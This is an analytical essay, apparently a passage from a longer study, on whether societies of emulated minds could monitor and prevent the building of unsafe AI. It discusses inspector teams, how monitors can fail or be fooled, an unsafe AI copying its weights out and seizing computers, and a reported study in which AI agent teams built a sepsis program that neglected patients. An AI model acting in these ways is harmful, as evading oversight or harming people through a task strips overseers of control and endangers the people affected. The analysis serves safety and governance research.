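When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a group with slightly more productive workers can outbid others for computers. Shulman argues that superorganisms would have this advantage because they could use a fresh copy for every task and delete failed experiments without anyone objecting. Emulations that cared about their own survival and lived on wages might then earn too little to keep running.

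A superorganism could also profit from its inventions without relying on the courts. In Shulman's example, a clan develops a better way to train engineers. If the improved engineers copied themselves freely, they would drive their wages down to the cost of running them, and the clan would earn little from its research. Loyal members would refrain from making extra copies, even if copying were easy and nobody would stop them. Avoiding an unsafe build would take similar restraint, but limiting copies makes the clan richer, while refraining from building AI might make it poorer.

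Regulation might not stop superorganisms from spreading, because a country that banned them might fall behind economically and be less willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. People who care about themselves would see a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would see a temporary loss of copies that it could replace after using the spoils of war to build new hardware.

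The first emulations on the market may be less dependable than this implies. Shulman warned in his 2012 paper that productive but unstable emulations could come first, and that a business or state that waited for trustworthy ones might lose an enormous competitive advantage.

Hanson expects clans to be close, but not nearly that close. In *The Age of Em*, emulations trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins. A clan raises money, negotiates with employers and accepts legal liability as a unit, and outsiders call all its members by one name, such as "John". If one John committed fraud, employers would have a reason to distrust the others, and the clan might have to pay for the damage. The clan would therefore have a motive to discipline its members even if none of them would die for it.

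Liability and reputation give a clan less reason to restrain its members from risking the worst disasters. No clan could pay compensation for a catastrophe that killed most of the people it would owe, and its reputation would be worthless if no customers survived. The clan would mainly fear that someone might catch a member trying to build unsafe AI and blame the whole clan.

Hanson also predicts that copies of the same person will mostly stay apart. He expects clans to avoid internal arguments and competition, and most social settings to include only one member of any clan, because more would complicate relationships. Emulations would put more energy into identifying with their teams and jobs than with their clans. If an engineer started a secret AI project, colleagues from other clans would probably be in the best position to notice.

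Identical twins are the closest thing we have to copies of one person. In *Cooperation and competition between twins* (Segal and Hershberger, 1999), 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged 10 to 82, played the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player in this game gains by exploiting the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. The identical twins cooperated more often, and their cooperation was more sustained.

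Copies might cooperate more than twins do, since they would share every memory up to the moment of copying. But twins have also spent years getting to know each other, which new copies would not have done. More importantly, the game tests whether two people treat each other well, not whether one would stop the other from harming somebody else. People who cooperate well might also be good at hiding a dangerous project together.

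### Hanson's case against superorganisms

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog, Hanson argues that shared values may take more effort to maintain than they are worth. He suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that a large mind can easily store and copy, but he doubts that values can be separated so easily from the rest of a mind. If copies adapted to different jobs, their values might change along with their skills, and finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of effort.

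Deleting copies early would avoid most of this drift, but the clan would lose what those copies had learned. Copies that mastered different jobs might have no easy way to merge their knowledge, and a single version that was fairly good at everything would be worse at each job than a specialist. *The Age of Em* estimates that using copies that last less than a day would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but these copies would miss the chance to learn from their work.

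Shulman partly answers this objection by pointing out that a clan can take new snapshots of copies that have learned something useful. But those copies have also had new experiences, so the clan would have to test each new snapshot's loyalty again. A clan with a thousand kinds of specialist would need a separate set of tests for each kind.

Original research takes a long time, so the members most able to invent a new kind of AI, including an unsafe one, would be those the clan had allowed to learn for years. They would also have had the most time to drift.

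Hanson's other main objection is that people already have easier ways to cooperate, such as property rights, contracts and trade. Farmers have long accepted that they would starve if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and they didn't need a superorganism to make them accept it. An emulation could agree before copying itself that each copy's life will end when it can no longer pay to run. Emulations would need property rights anyway to prevent other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a clan would take little extra effort.

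Shulman is less confident about the law. Emulated workers would account for a much larger share of business costs than software does today, so businesses would be far more tempted to pirate them. He thinks patents and copyrights could help but would be ethically and practically difficult to enforce.

A contract would restrain an emulation experimenting in private only if she expected to be caught, whereas a member who shared the clan's aims would hold back even if she were certain that nobody would find out. If Hanson is right that emulations will cooperate mostly through contracts, clans will do little to prevent secret projects.

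Hanson observes that strong loyalty has rarely worked on a large scale. The parts of one brain share values more than the members of a species do, and a firm or team is usually more united than a nation. He therefore expects groups of emulations to be only somewhat larger than today's organisations, although he accepts that copies of the same trained worker would coordinate a bit more easily.

The history of nations may be a poor guide to how united a copy clan would be. Nations consist mostly of strangers with different interests, and no government has ever been able to reset its citizens' loyalties to what they were a week earlier. Still, a clan of a million would have to be far more united than any nation to prevent every member from building unsafe AI.

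One reader of Hanson's post added that it matters which values a clan shares. If every member believes that the individual comes first, they agree perfectly but have no reason to make sacrifices for each other.

### When everyone cares but nobody checks

Hanson notes that even people with identical values can coordinate badly, and experiments with AI now provide some evidence of this. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but behaved less well by the standards developers train their models to follow.

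Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Any patient with sepsis whom the program missed would die. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching that many of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the agents had to either exceed the budget or let more patients die.

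Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and compared the teams with a single agent doing the whole job. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the programs built by teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than those built by the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

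Much of the difference seems to have come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. The programmers mostly stuck to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it if they noticed. In a statistical analysis across the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

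Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some of the models. The remedy that worked most reliably had the manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work. With this arrangement, the share of cases caught was about 32 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team.

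The gap between teams and single agents was usually smaller in other tasks. In a task to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, it was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models, and diffusion of responsibility did not explain it as clearly. In a third set of tasks, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients such as a company trying to evade sanctions. Claude Opus 4.1's teams behaved noticeably worse than a single agent, but most of the other models showed smaller differences.

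All the models came from Anthropic, and the researchers assigned the agents narrow roles. In the ordinary sepsis teams, the agents couldn't message each other. Emulated copies of a person would remember the same life and could presumably talk to each other. But psychologists first described diffusion of responsibility in humans, in studies of bystanders who failed to help in an emergency, so emulations might well be prone to it too.

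Members of a clan could produce an unsafe AI together even if every one of them would have refused to build it alone. This could happen in a large project if each copy wrote one component and assumed that another had checked the whole design. Appointing a safety lead for each project might prevent this, and copying would make it easy to do so. However, a lead from the same clan would tend to make the same mistakes as the other copies about which designs were safe.

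### A collective copied from one person

*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a post by an employee of the European AI Office writing in a personal capacity, disputes the central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. For comparison, the post describes a clan of billions of emulations of one sensible and benevolent person, running at a hundred times human speed, and proposes some rules for it.

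Every copy would stop after twenty subjective years to limit value drift. Most of the population would be less than one subjective year removed from the original person, and a younger copy would monitor each older one. The copies would also agree among themselves to avoid destructive competition.

At a hundred times human speed, twenty subjective years would take 73 days, and one subjective year would take less than four days. Suppose the population is steady and each copy serves either one subjective year or the full twenty. To keep most copies under one subjective year old, the collective could let only about one new copy in 19 continue past its first year. Copies past their first year would then make up nearly half of the population, and they would live long enough to become experts in designing AI.

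A young copy would probably notice if an older one had become cruel or fanatical, because she would remember how they both once thought. She would be much worse at spotting a mistake that came from their shared temperament or beliefs. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the harm from building is three times the size of a typical error, and that an older copy has wrongly decided to build. The table shows how often a second person would independently make the same mistake, assuming normally distributed errors.

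| Who checks the decision | Chance that the checker also favours building |
|---|---|
| A stranger whose errors are independent | 0.13% |
| A copy, with a correlation of 0.5 | 6% |
| A copy, with a correlation of 0.9 | 45% |
| A copy, with a correlation of 0.99 | 82% |

So younger and more faithful watchers are better at detecting drift but worse at detecting an error that was there from the start. One reader of the post pointed out that even well-meaning copies would share the same blind spots. Another suggested that a text that could corrupt one new copy might corrupt every new copy in the same way. That comment was about a similar collective of AI models, but identical emulations could have the same weakness.

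The rules would also take a lot of labor. If every older copy had a full-time watcher, half of the collective would be watching the other half. The post accepts that the precautions are burdensome but argues that billions of clever people working for twenty years each would still be very powerful. That is convincing if the collective's rivals are ordinary humans, but a rival clan of the same size that skipped the precautions could do about twice as much useful work. One reader predicted that anyone who didn't keep restarting their minds would win a conflict with someone who did.

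The rules are meant to stop the collective from turning against humanity, but they do not ban building designed AI. Another reader worried that billions of very fast, clever people might try to build superintelligence themselves, which would bring disaster in months instead of years. The original person's kindness would not prevent this if she believed the AI would be safe.

### When a loyal clan wants to build

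Loyalty could greatly reduce the number of separate deciders. If each of the thousand clans in the earlier example obeyed one leader, the risk would be the same as if the copies within each clan always decided alike. The chance that at least one clan would build unsafe AI by mistake would be 0.03% if the net harm of building is five times the typical error in estimating it, but 74% if the harm is three times that error.

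If each clan followed its members' majority opinion instead of a leader, and the members' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the 74% would fall to about 54%. Voting cancels out the errors that members make individually but not the error they all share.

A clan that decided to build unsafe AI would probably keep the secret more easily than a group of strangers would. Suppose a human project has 1,000 staff, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in any given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is 63%. If the staff were copies who always decided alike, the chance would be 0.1%. Whistleblowing needs only one person to act, so having many independent minds makes the world safer here, and loyalty removes that protection.

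Outsiders might find it hard to punish a united clan. In *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that emulation clans could form even more effective coalitions than today's families, so legal decisions might need stronger protection from their influence. He also expects favouritism within clans to cause more trouble than family nepotism does today. A clan with members in the courts or the police might be able to protect its AI project.

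Strong loyalty within clans could also make them more hostile to each other. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take greater risks when they dislike the idea of a rival winning. If there are two teams, neither knows its own skill or the other's, and μ is 1, raising enmity from 0.6 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 17% to 50%. Nobody knows whether loyalty would increase enmity between clans of emulations, but a clan whose members would die for its aims might also care a great deal about who controls the first powerful AI.

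Superorganisms might also be more willing to gamble. The one in Shulman's war example accepts the loss of 90% of its members because it can replace them. An unsafe AI might leave it nothing to rebuild with, and then it would have as much reason for caution as anyone else. But a clan that had hidden saved states somewhere safe might expect to survive a disaster that killed everyone else.

If a clan's members were loyal enough for it to control them, a clan that wanted to avoid a race could promise that none of them would build unsafe AI. No human government can guarantee that about its citizens. Rival clans would still need a way to check that the clan was keeping its promise.

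## Whether emulations could watch one another closely enough

A clan's promise not to build unsafe AI is of little use to its rivals unless they can check that the clan is keeping it. Emulations would be well suited to checking, because anyone with one trusted inspector could copy it a billion times. But there would be much more to check, since any emulation with spare computing power could be running something dangerous.

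### Monitors copied from one trusted mind

Shulman suggests that a government could test the loyalty of a saved emulation, then run enough copies of it to staff its entire army, bureaucracy and police. It would replace each copy regularly to prevent value drift. There might be one copy for every other resident. The government could use these copies to prohibit weapons of mass destruction, regulate experiments on emulations, or uphold a liberal democratic constitution. Shulman warns that it could also use them to create a permanent totalitarian state.

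An emulation enforcing a simple ban on building powerful designed AI has an easier job than one judging whether an AI design is safe, where copies tend to share each other's mistakes. The monitor only has to notice that somebody is building such an AI. If it is loyal to the rule, it can do that even when it thinks this particular AI would be harmless.

One country's monitors would not reassure another country, however. For two nations that distrust each other, each governed by copies from a different superorganism, Shulman proposes joint inspection teams containing copies from both sides. Each team would run inside an open-source program that protected it from tampering. Its members would watch the same sensory feeds and test people in both countries for violations of the treaty, and each member could alert the outside world independently. Their messages would be public and too short to hide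 a code in. The inspectors would also return regularly to their saved states, forgetting any military secrets they had seen, so each country would have less reason to keep them out.

Any one member can raise the alarm, so the most suspicious member decides for the whole team. If each of ten inspectors has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly suspecting a violation, the team has about a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. Inspectors who are reset after every visit also forget what they saw, so they may miss a project that looks suspicious only over several months. They could leave notes for the next team, but notes long enough to be useful might also be long enough to contain secrets.

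### Inspectors that exist for one case

Hanson applies a similar idea to ordinary policing. In *Rules*, he describes an isolated copy of a police officer that examines someone's private data in detail and then ends. If the copy finds no violation, outsiders learn only that.

*The Age of Em* also describes "safes", sealed environments that return a single bit of information, such as yes or no. Two emulations each put a copy of themselves inside. One copy explains a secret to the other, which then reports whether it is convinced. An engineer could use a safe to ask whether her AI design broke the law without giving anyone else the means to build it.

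Saved states could also help with investigations. Hanson suggests that courts could use an archived copy of a mind from just before an event to find out what someone knew and intended at the time. This might distinguish an engineer who misunderstood a rule from one who was planning to break it.

All of this depends on computers that nobody can secretly tamper with. An accused engineer would need to be sure that the safe had deleted the inspector, and the police would need to be sure that they had seen the engineer's real data. If computers are as insecure as Eckersley and Sandberg fear they might be, neither could be.

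### How reliable the monitors would have to be

Suppose that emulations make 1,000 serious attempts to build unsafe AI over some period. If monitors stop 99% of them, ten succeed on average. Monitors would have to stop 99.999% to keep the expected number of successes to 0.01, or about a 1% chance that any attempt succeeds.

They would also raise false alarms. Suppose there are a billion residents, and monitoring wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. The police then have a million false alarms and at most 1,000 real ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that frightened governments might lock people up whenever some unreliable indicators suggested more than a 1% chance that they would try to destroy a city. An alarm in this example wouldn't meet even that standard.

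Repeated checks can improve both figures. The table is based on the assumptions that each check catches 99% of real attempts and flags 0.1% of innocent residents, and that the checks' errors are independent.

| Checks on each resident | Expected number of successful attempts | Innocent residents flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, and the police act only if both raise an alarm | 20 | 1,000 | About half |
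| Three, and the police act if any raises an alarm | 0.001 | 3 million | 1 in 3,000 |
| Four, and the police act if at least two raise an alarm | 0.004 | 6,000 | 1 in 7 |

Four ordinary checks could therefore meet a standard that no single check could come close to meeting, but only if they were independent. Four copies of one monitor looking at the same evidence would not be. If one attempt in a thousand looked innocent to every copy, one attempt would succeed on average no matter how many copies were checking, and the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. Some innocent work might also look suspicious to every copy. Monitors from four different clans would do better, as would monitors who looked at different evidence, such as a suspect's electricity use and her conversations.

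Surveillance also deters people from trying. If it deterred 99% of would-be builders, ten attempts would remain, and stopping 99.9% of them would be enough. But any given alarm would be even less likely to be real, because only ten real ones would be mixed in with the same million false ones.

Bostrom doubts that deterrence would work on everyone. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual of people willing to destroy civilisation. Among a billion emulations, that would be over a thousand. He says halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. The number of such people needed to cause a catastrophe is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and halving the residual matters only if that number falls in a small part of the range.

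Honest builders may also be hard to deter. Someone who expects her AI to cure every disease may think a prison sentence is worth it, or that nobody will want to punish her once the AI works. A copy due for deletion that evening has little to lose in any case, although it might worry about what would happen to the rest of its clan.

### What the monitoring would cost

A monitor that runs as fast as the resident it watches would need about as much computing power as the resident. If every resident had a full-time monitor, half of all the computing power used for minds would go to monitoring. Even if someone compressed emulations until each needed only a tenth of a GPU, a billion monitors would need 100 million GPUs, about as many as the LessWrong memo projected for the whole world at the end of 2027.

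With wages near subsistence, most residents couldn't pay for this monitoring through taxes. It would also be morally troubling, because if each monitor works for one subjective day and is then deleted, filling a billion posts would mean 365 billion deletions every subjective year.

Bostrom describes a much cheaper system for humans, the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. If this cost about $140 per person per year, covering everyone would cost less than 1% of world income. An automatic filter could also screen emulations, so that a monitor would look only at what it flagged.

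Random sampling could also need about one monitor for every 100 residents, with each resident watched for random hours adding up to 1% of the time. A project lasting 100 subjective days would then receive 24 visits on average. If the monitor had a 50% chance of recognising the project on each visit, the project would escape detection about six times in a million, which meets the 99.999% standard. But a project that took a single subjective day would escape 89% of the time. Sampling therefore works well against long training runs but would miss most quick crimes, such as stealing a finished AI model.

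An inspector could avoid disturbing anyone by examining a recent saved state of an emulation instead of the running mind. An emulation building unsafe AI then wouldn't know when to behave well.

### Where watching could fail

Monitors can't stop attempts in places they aren't allowed to enter. If 1% of the 1,000 attempts took place in countries that refused inspectors, ten would go ahead however good the monitoring was elsewhere. To keep the expected number of successes at 0.01, no more than one attempt in 100,000 could take place outside the monitoring system.

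Bostrom reaches the same conclusion about any technology that would let one person kill billions. He argues that letting even one state opt out would be unacceptable, even if it were well run and opted out because its constitution guaranteed privacy. Other countries would see it much as they see a failed state that shelters pirates.

Speed also makes monitoring harder. At a thousandfold speed-up, an emulation lives through a subjective year in less than nine hours, so a human inspector who went home for the night would miss more than a year of its life. The monitors would have to be nearby emulations running at a similar speed. A signal takes at least 33 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres, which would feel like 33 seconds to them. But fast inspectors would have centuries of subjective time to find a training run that lasted 100 days.

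Encryption could make a mind unreadable from the outside. Bostrom says his Panopticon wouldn't need to break codes, because it could watch what people typed and what appeared on their screens. But an emulation living in virtual reality might have no physical keyboard or screen to film. A monitor could then see what it was doing only from inside the same protected program, unless the law forbade running minds in any form that inspectors couldn't read.

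Such a law would require emulations to give up a great deal of privacy, because an emulation's memory contains its private thoughts. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft, which could lead to slavery or torture, and to protect themselves against it. Any access that let the police read a mind might also help a thief steal it.

The monitors could go wrong too. If each of a billion monitors had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupt, about 1,000 would. If they worked in pairs from different clans and failed independently, the expected number of pairs in which both were corrupt would be 0.0005. That is a strong argument for Shulman's mixed teams, even within one country. A flaw in the saved state would be worse, because every monitor copied from it would share the flaw, and those monitors would have seen any dangerous designs the residents came up with.

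### Checking computers instead of minds

Inspectors could also check what people's computers are doing instead of examining their minds. Researchers have studied this for treaties on today's AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

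*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty under which inspectors would continuously verify how declared clusters of AI chips were being used, partly by measuring power, heat and network traffic. If they couldn't rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and the inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The draft compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance alongside its inspections of nuclear sites.

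Switching off the chips would be a much harsher remedy in a world of emulations, because people could be running on them. If inspectors switched off a computer they were unsure about, any people on it could be restarted later from saved states, but they would have lost their jobs and possibly years of calendar time.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. It divides enforcement into preventing rule-breaking on monitored chips, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to become infeasible first as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls.

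Epoch AI used public sources to locate facilities containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so determined inspectors could find more. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them, including chips whose location it didn't know.

New chips are easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, but warns that designing verification to withstand highly capable AI may be very difficult. Billions of emulated engineers thinking a thousand times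 faster than humans might be just as difficult to withstand.

Monitoring chips would be a good way to control AI in a world of emulations if few computers were powerful enough to train unsafe AI. But if hardware became so plentiful that every emulation ran on a computer capable of training Grok 4 in 17 months, inspectors would have to monitor every emulation's computer. If emulations were instead compressed to run on small computers, anyone building unsafe AI would have to combine many of these computers, and inspectors could concentrate on large groups of machines working together.

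Inspectors would also have to distinguish AI training from running an emulation, which might use a lot of power for long periods too. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the method on people trying to hide what they are doing. Ansari also found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Wrongly flagging 5% of a billion home computers would cause 50 million false alarms.

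Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that those most useful for treaties are the least developed. One is a meter built into each chip to count its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. This delay matters a lot for today's AI, but much less for emulations if they are decades away. By then, however, chip factories might be so common that inspectors could no longer track every new chip.

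A breakable meter could still work if it showed signs of tampering. Ansari argues for this kind of tamper-evident hardware, which works much like IAEA seals. An inspector would have to check the hardware before the forbidden AI was finished, and someone would have to be able to act on the report.

### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

Whether such intrusive monitoring is justified depends on how dangerous the technology is. In his vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

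Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing forbidden acts, the world can't reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

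As an example, he imagines that anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might try to keep the discovery secret, but closing every physics department would make people wonder why, and some would work it out. Governments also could not confiscate all the glass and metal. After a few cities were destroyed, people might support police raids on private homes and summary executions.

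If a single emulation could cheaply build an AI capable of mass destruction, the world would face a similar problem, although some builders of unsafe AI would mean well, unlike the bombers in Bostrom's example. His solution would cover both well-meaning and malicious builders. He argues for policing that can very reliably prevent acts that an overwhelming majority strongly oppose, and for global governance strong enough to stop states from committing such acts or sheltering those who do.

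He claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. He also leaves open whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance would outweigh their dangers. He says the strength of his argument for them is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is correct.

Waiting for clear evidence of danger might be risky, because a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning could come only days in advance. Bostrom suggests that governments could build one ahead of time and hardly use it. Emulations would make this easier, because a government could save its emulated monitors and start a billion of them in an emergency, although it would need enough computers to run them and access to everyone else's computers. Bostrom also says that people may never support drastic measures if nothing terrible happens first. This is a particular problem with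 unsafe AI if the first disaster is too large to recover from.

### The danger of permanent tyranny

Bryan Caplan, the economist who criticised Hanson's book, thinks world government could be more dangerous than the disasters it is supposed to prevent. In a post for Econlib (2008), he quotes his own chapter on totalitarianism, which gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He argues that the history of totalitarianism shows that "moderation and inaction are underrated", and he fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday could become the excuse for creating such a government.

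In an earlier post for Econlib (2005), he explains why he thinks such regimes have not lasted. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to move towards a market economy after Mao. A regime can last only if its next leaders still believe in it. But while free countries exist, it has to expose future leaders to outside influences to avoid falling behind, and this can weaken their commitment. He concludes that the greatest dangers are political movement towards world government and technology that solves the problem of succession.

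Emulation could completely solve a dictator's problem of succession, since he could rule without ever dying and return to a saved state whenever his convictions weakened. His police could do the same, as Salamon suggested with her example of Big Brother. Hanson expects emulated minds to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries and lose out to younger ones. A dictator who kept resetting himself would avoid this decline but would never learn much, which would be a serious weakness against foreign rivals but would hardly matter if he ruled the world.

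Bostrom accepts much of this. He writes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good, because the regime might never let anyone try an alternative. The forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises his argument as a case for mass surveillance. A reader replied that Bostrom himself discusses the dangers. The writer conceded that the wording had been careless and agreed that Bostrom was presenting one consideration in favour of surveillance, not an overall verdict. The writer still thought Bostrom's narrower claim was wrong.

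A more practical reply is that the monitoring could be very limited. One of Hanson's short-lived inspectors could look for unsafe AI and report nothing about a resident's politics, religion or love life. This would be much less intrusive than a human secret police whose officers remember what they hear. But somebody has to decide what counts as a violation. A government that controlled the inspectors could make it a violation to criticize the government, and the inspectors would enforce that rule just as efficiently.

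Shulman's joint teams offer some protection against this. If the inspectors came from several rival clans and their instructions were public, a government couldn't change the rules in secret, and any member of a team could report an attempt. I think this is the best answer available, but the protection would disappear if the clans agreed to divide power among themselves.

Much of the disagreement depends on how likely disaster is without surveillance. Caplan wrote in 2008 that, of a long list of threats that included AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. Suppose that permanent tyranny would be as bad as an AI catastrophe, and that worldwide monitoring would raise the probability of tyranny from Caplan's 5% to 15%. Monitoring would then be worthwhile only if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 2% would therefore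 reject monitoring, while someone who thinks that a billion potential builders make catastrophe almost certain would accept it.

### How joint enforcement could become a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the most important features of its territory, such as taxation. A democratic world republic would count, even if its citizens pursued conflicting goals, and so would a moral code that everybody enforced on everybody else.

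His last example is close to what Shulman proposes. Suppose two powerful clans agree not to build unsafe AI and let joint teams inspect them. Other clans have a reason to join if members trade freely with each other and treat outsiders with suspicion. As membership grows, the remaining outsiders look more dangerous, because only they could still build in secret, and the members eventually insist on inspecting them too. Once the teams can watch everyone and stop anyone from building a weapon or an AI that could challenge the agreement, the members have created a singleton, even if none of them meant to. Shulman expects that extending his protocols could have this result.

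In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson questions whether superorganisms would ever grow to the size of a civilisation, because he doubts loyalty in large groups. But a treaty doesn't require its members to share values. Shulman designed the joint teams for clans that distrust each other, so these teams might spread more widely than loyalty could.

Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. In his view, its great advantage is that it could solve global coordination problems, including arms races. But it would also remove several ways the world now recovers from bad government. People can now leave a badly run country or copy what works in a better one, and more successful rivals may overtake the badly run country. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, and good enough surveillance could keep it in power for ever.

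The period before a singleton is complete might be especially dangerous. Bostrom warns against trying to create one by force while opponents still have significant power. A clan that expected permanent inspections to begin within a year might decide to build its AI before then.

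## Whether one unsafe system would be enough for a catastrophe

The argument from numbers has so far assumed that every unsafe AI would cause a disaster. That makes sense if the first dangerous AI would face only humans, who think far more slowly than it does. But in a world of emulations, it would face billions of minds that already run on computers, many of which might think as fast as it does. They might be able to stop it even after it was built.

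### Why the second transition might be milder

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom expects designed AI to arrive less explosively if emulations come first, because the emulations would already be numerous and fast compared with the new AI. He also thinks an AI is probably easier to control when its controllers are closer to it in ability. Emulations of unusually clever people would narrow the gap in ability further.

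Suppose an unsafe AI tries to escape by copying itself to another data centre. If its weights take up one terabyte, like those of today's largest open models, sending them over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes. Human guards might spend most of that time working out what the alarm meant. Emulations running a thousand times faster than people would have about nine subjective days to investigate and cut the connection. The AI could also think during those 13 minutes, but it would have much less of a speed advantage over emulations than over humans.

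Bostrom gives this argument little weight because the gap between designed AI and emulations could still be wide. Nine days wouldn't help defenders much if they couldn't understand what the AI was doing.

### What a designed AI could do that a copied brain could not

Engineers would have to understand how an emulation works to redesign it. Without that understanding, they could alter copies at random and keep the cleverest, though most changes would do damage and some might change the person's values. A designed AI that was good at AI research might be able to rewrite its own software, and each improvement could help it find the next. It might also use all the computers it could reach to run one very capable mind, while extra hardware would mostly let emulations run faster or in more copies.

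An unsafe AI could also run on the emulations' own computers. An early emulation might need 20,000 GPUs, while a leading AI model needs only a few. If each copy of the AI needed ten, the hardware for one emulation could run 2,000 copies. But if compressed emulations needed only a tenth of a GPU each, the AI would have to seize the computers of 100 emulations to run a single copy. Their friends would probably notice that they had stopped responding, so the AI would do better to take over idle computers.

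A reader replying to *The IABIED statement is not literally true* argues that a civilisation of human-level minds differs in many ways from one such mind, and that such a civilisation might build a much more powerful and badly misaligned AI, just as humans seem likely to do now. The reader was describing how Yudkowsky and Soares might respond to the post, but largely shares their view. The reader also compares a plan for safe AI to a design for a new rocket engine. Even if the design works on paper and every part passes its tests, the engine will almost certainly blow up the first time somebody fires it at full scale.

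The reply was about a collective of AI models, but emulations are human-level minds too. Their speed and numbers would help them both fight an unsafe AI and invent a more dangerous one. If the first unsafe AI were only slightly better than an emulated engineer, billions of them could probably defeat it. But they might have no chance against an AI that somebody had improved in secret for centuries of subjective time.

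### When defenders would win

Suppose an unsafe AI starts with a thousandth of the defenders' computing power. To match them through better software alone, it would have to double its efficiency about ten times. The defenders would have ten months to find it if each doubling took a month, but only ten days if each took a day. A lead in computing power therefore gives defenders more time, but how much depends on how quickly the AI improves.

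If the defenders captured a copy of the AI, they could try to improve themselves by studying its design, but they couldn't easily apply what they learned to their own minds, which are copied brains. They might have to build a second AI to fight the first, with no better way of controlling it than they had for the first.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) examines whether AI that follows its owners' intentions could protect the world from AI that doesn't. Defenders have to secure every weak point because an attacker needs only one. If winning in a single domain, such as biological weapons, is enough for a takeover, strong defences everywhere else don't help. Defenders also have to obey the law, so an AI police force, for instance, could act only after another AI had committed a crime, and only in its own country. Otto and SammyDMartin recommend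 several overlapping layers of defence but conclude that nobody knows which side has the advantage.

They judge that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, though they call these estimates speculative. Emulations would change what attackers could do in both. An engineered virus could kill humans but could not infect emulations. A hacker could pause, edit or steal an emulation by taking over the computer it ran on, and might even turn an emulated guard against the other defenders. An AI that wanted to kill everybody would need both kinds of weapon, but one that only wanted control might just need to take over the emulations' computers, because emulations would be doing most of the work.

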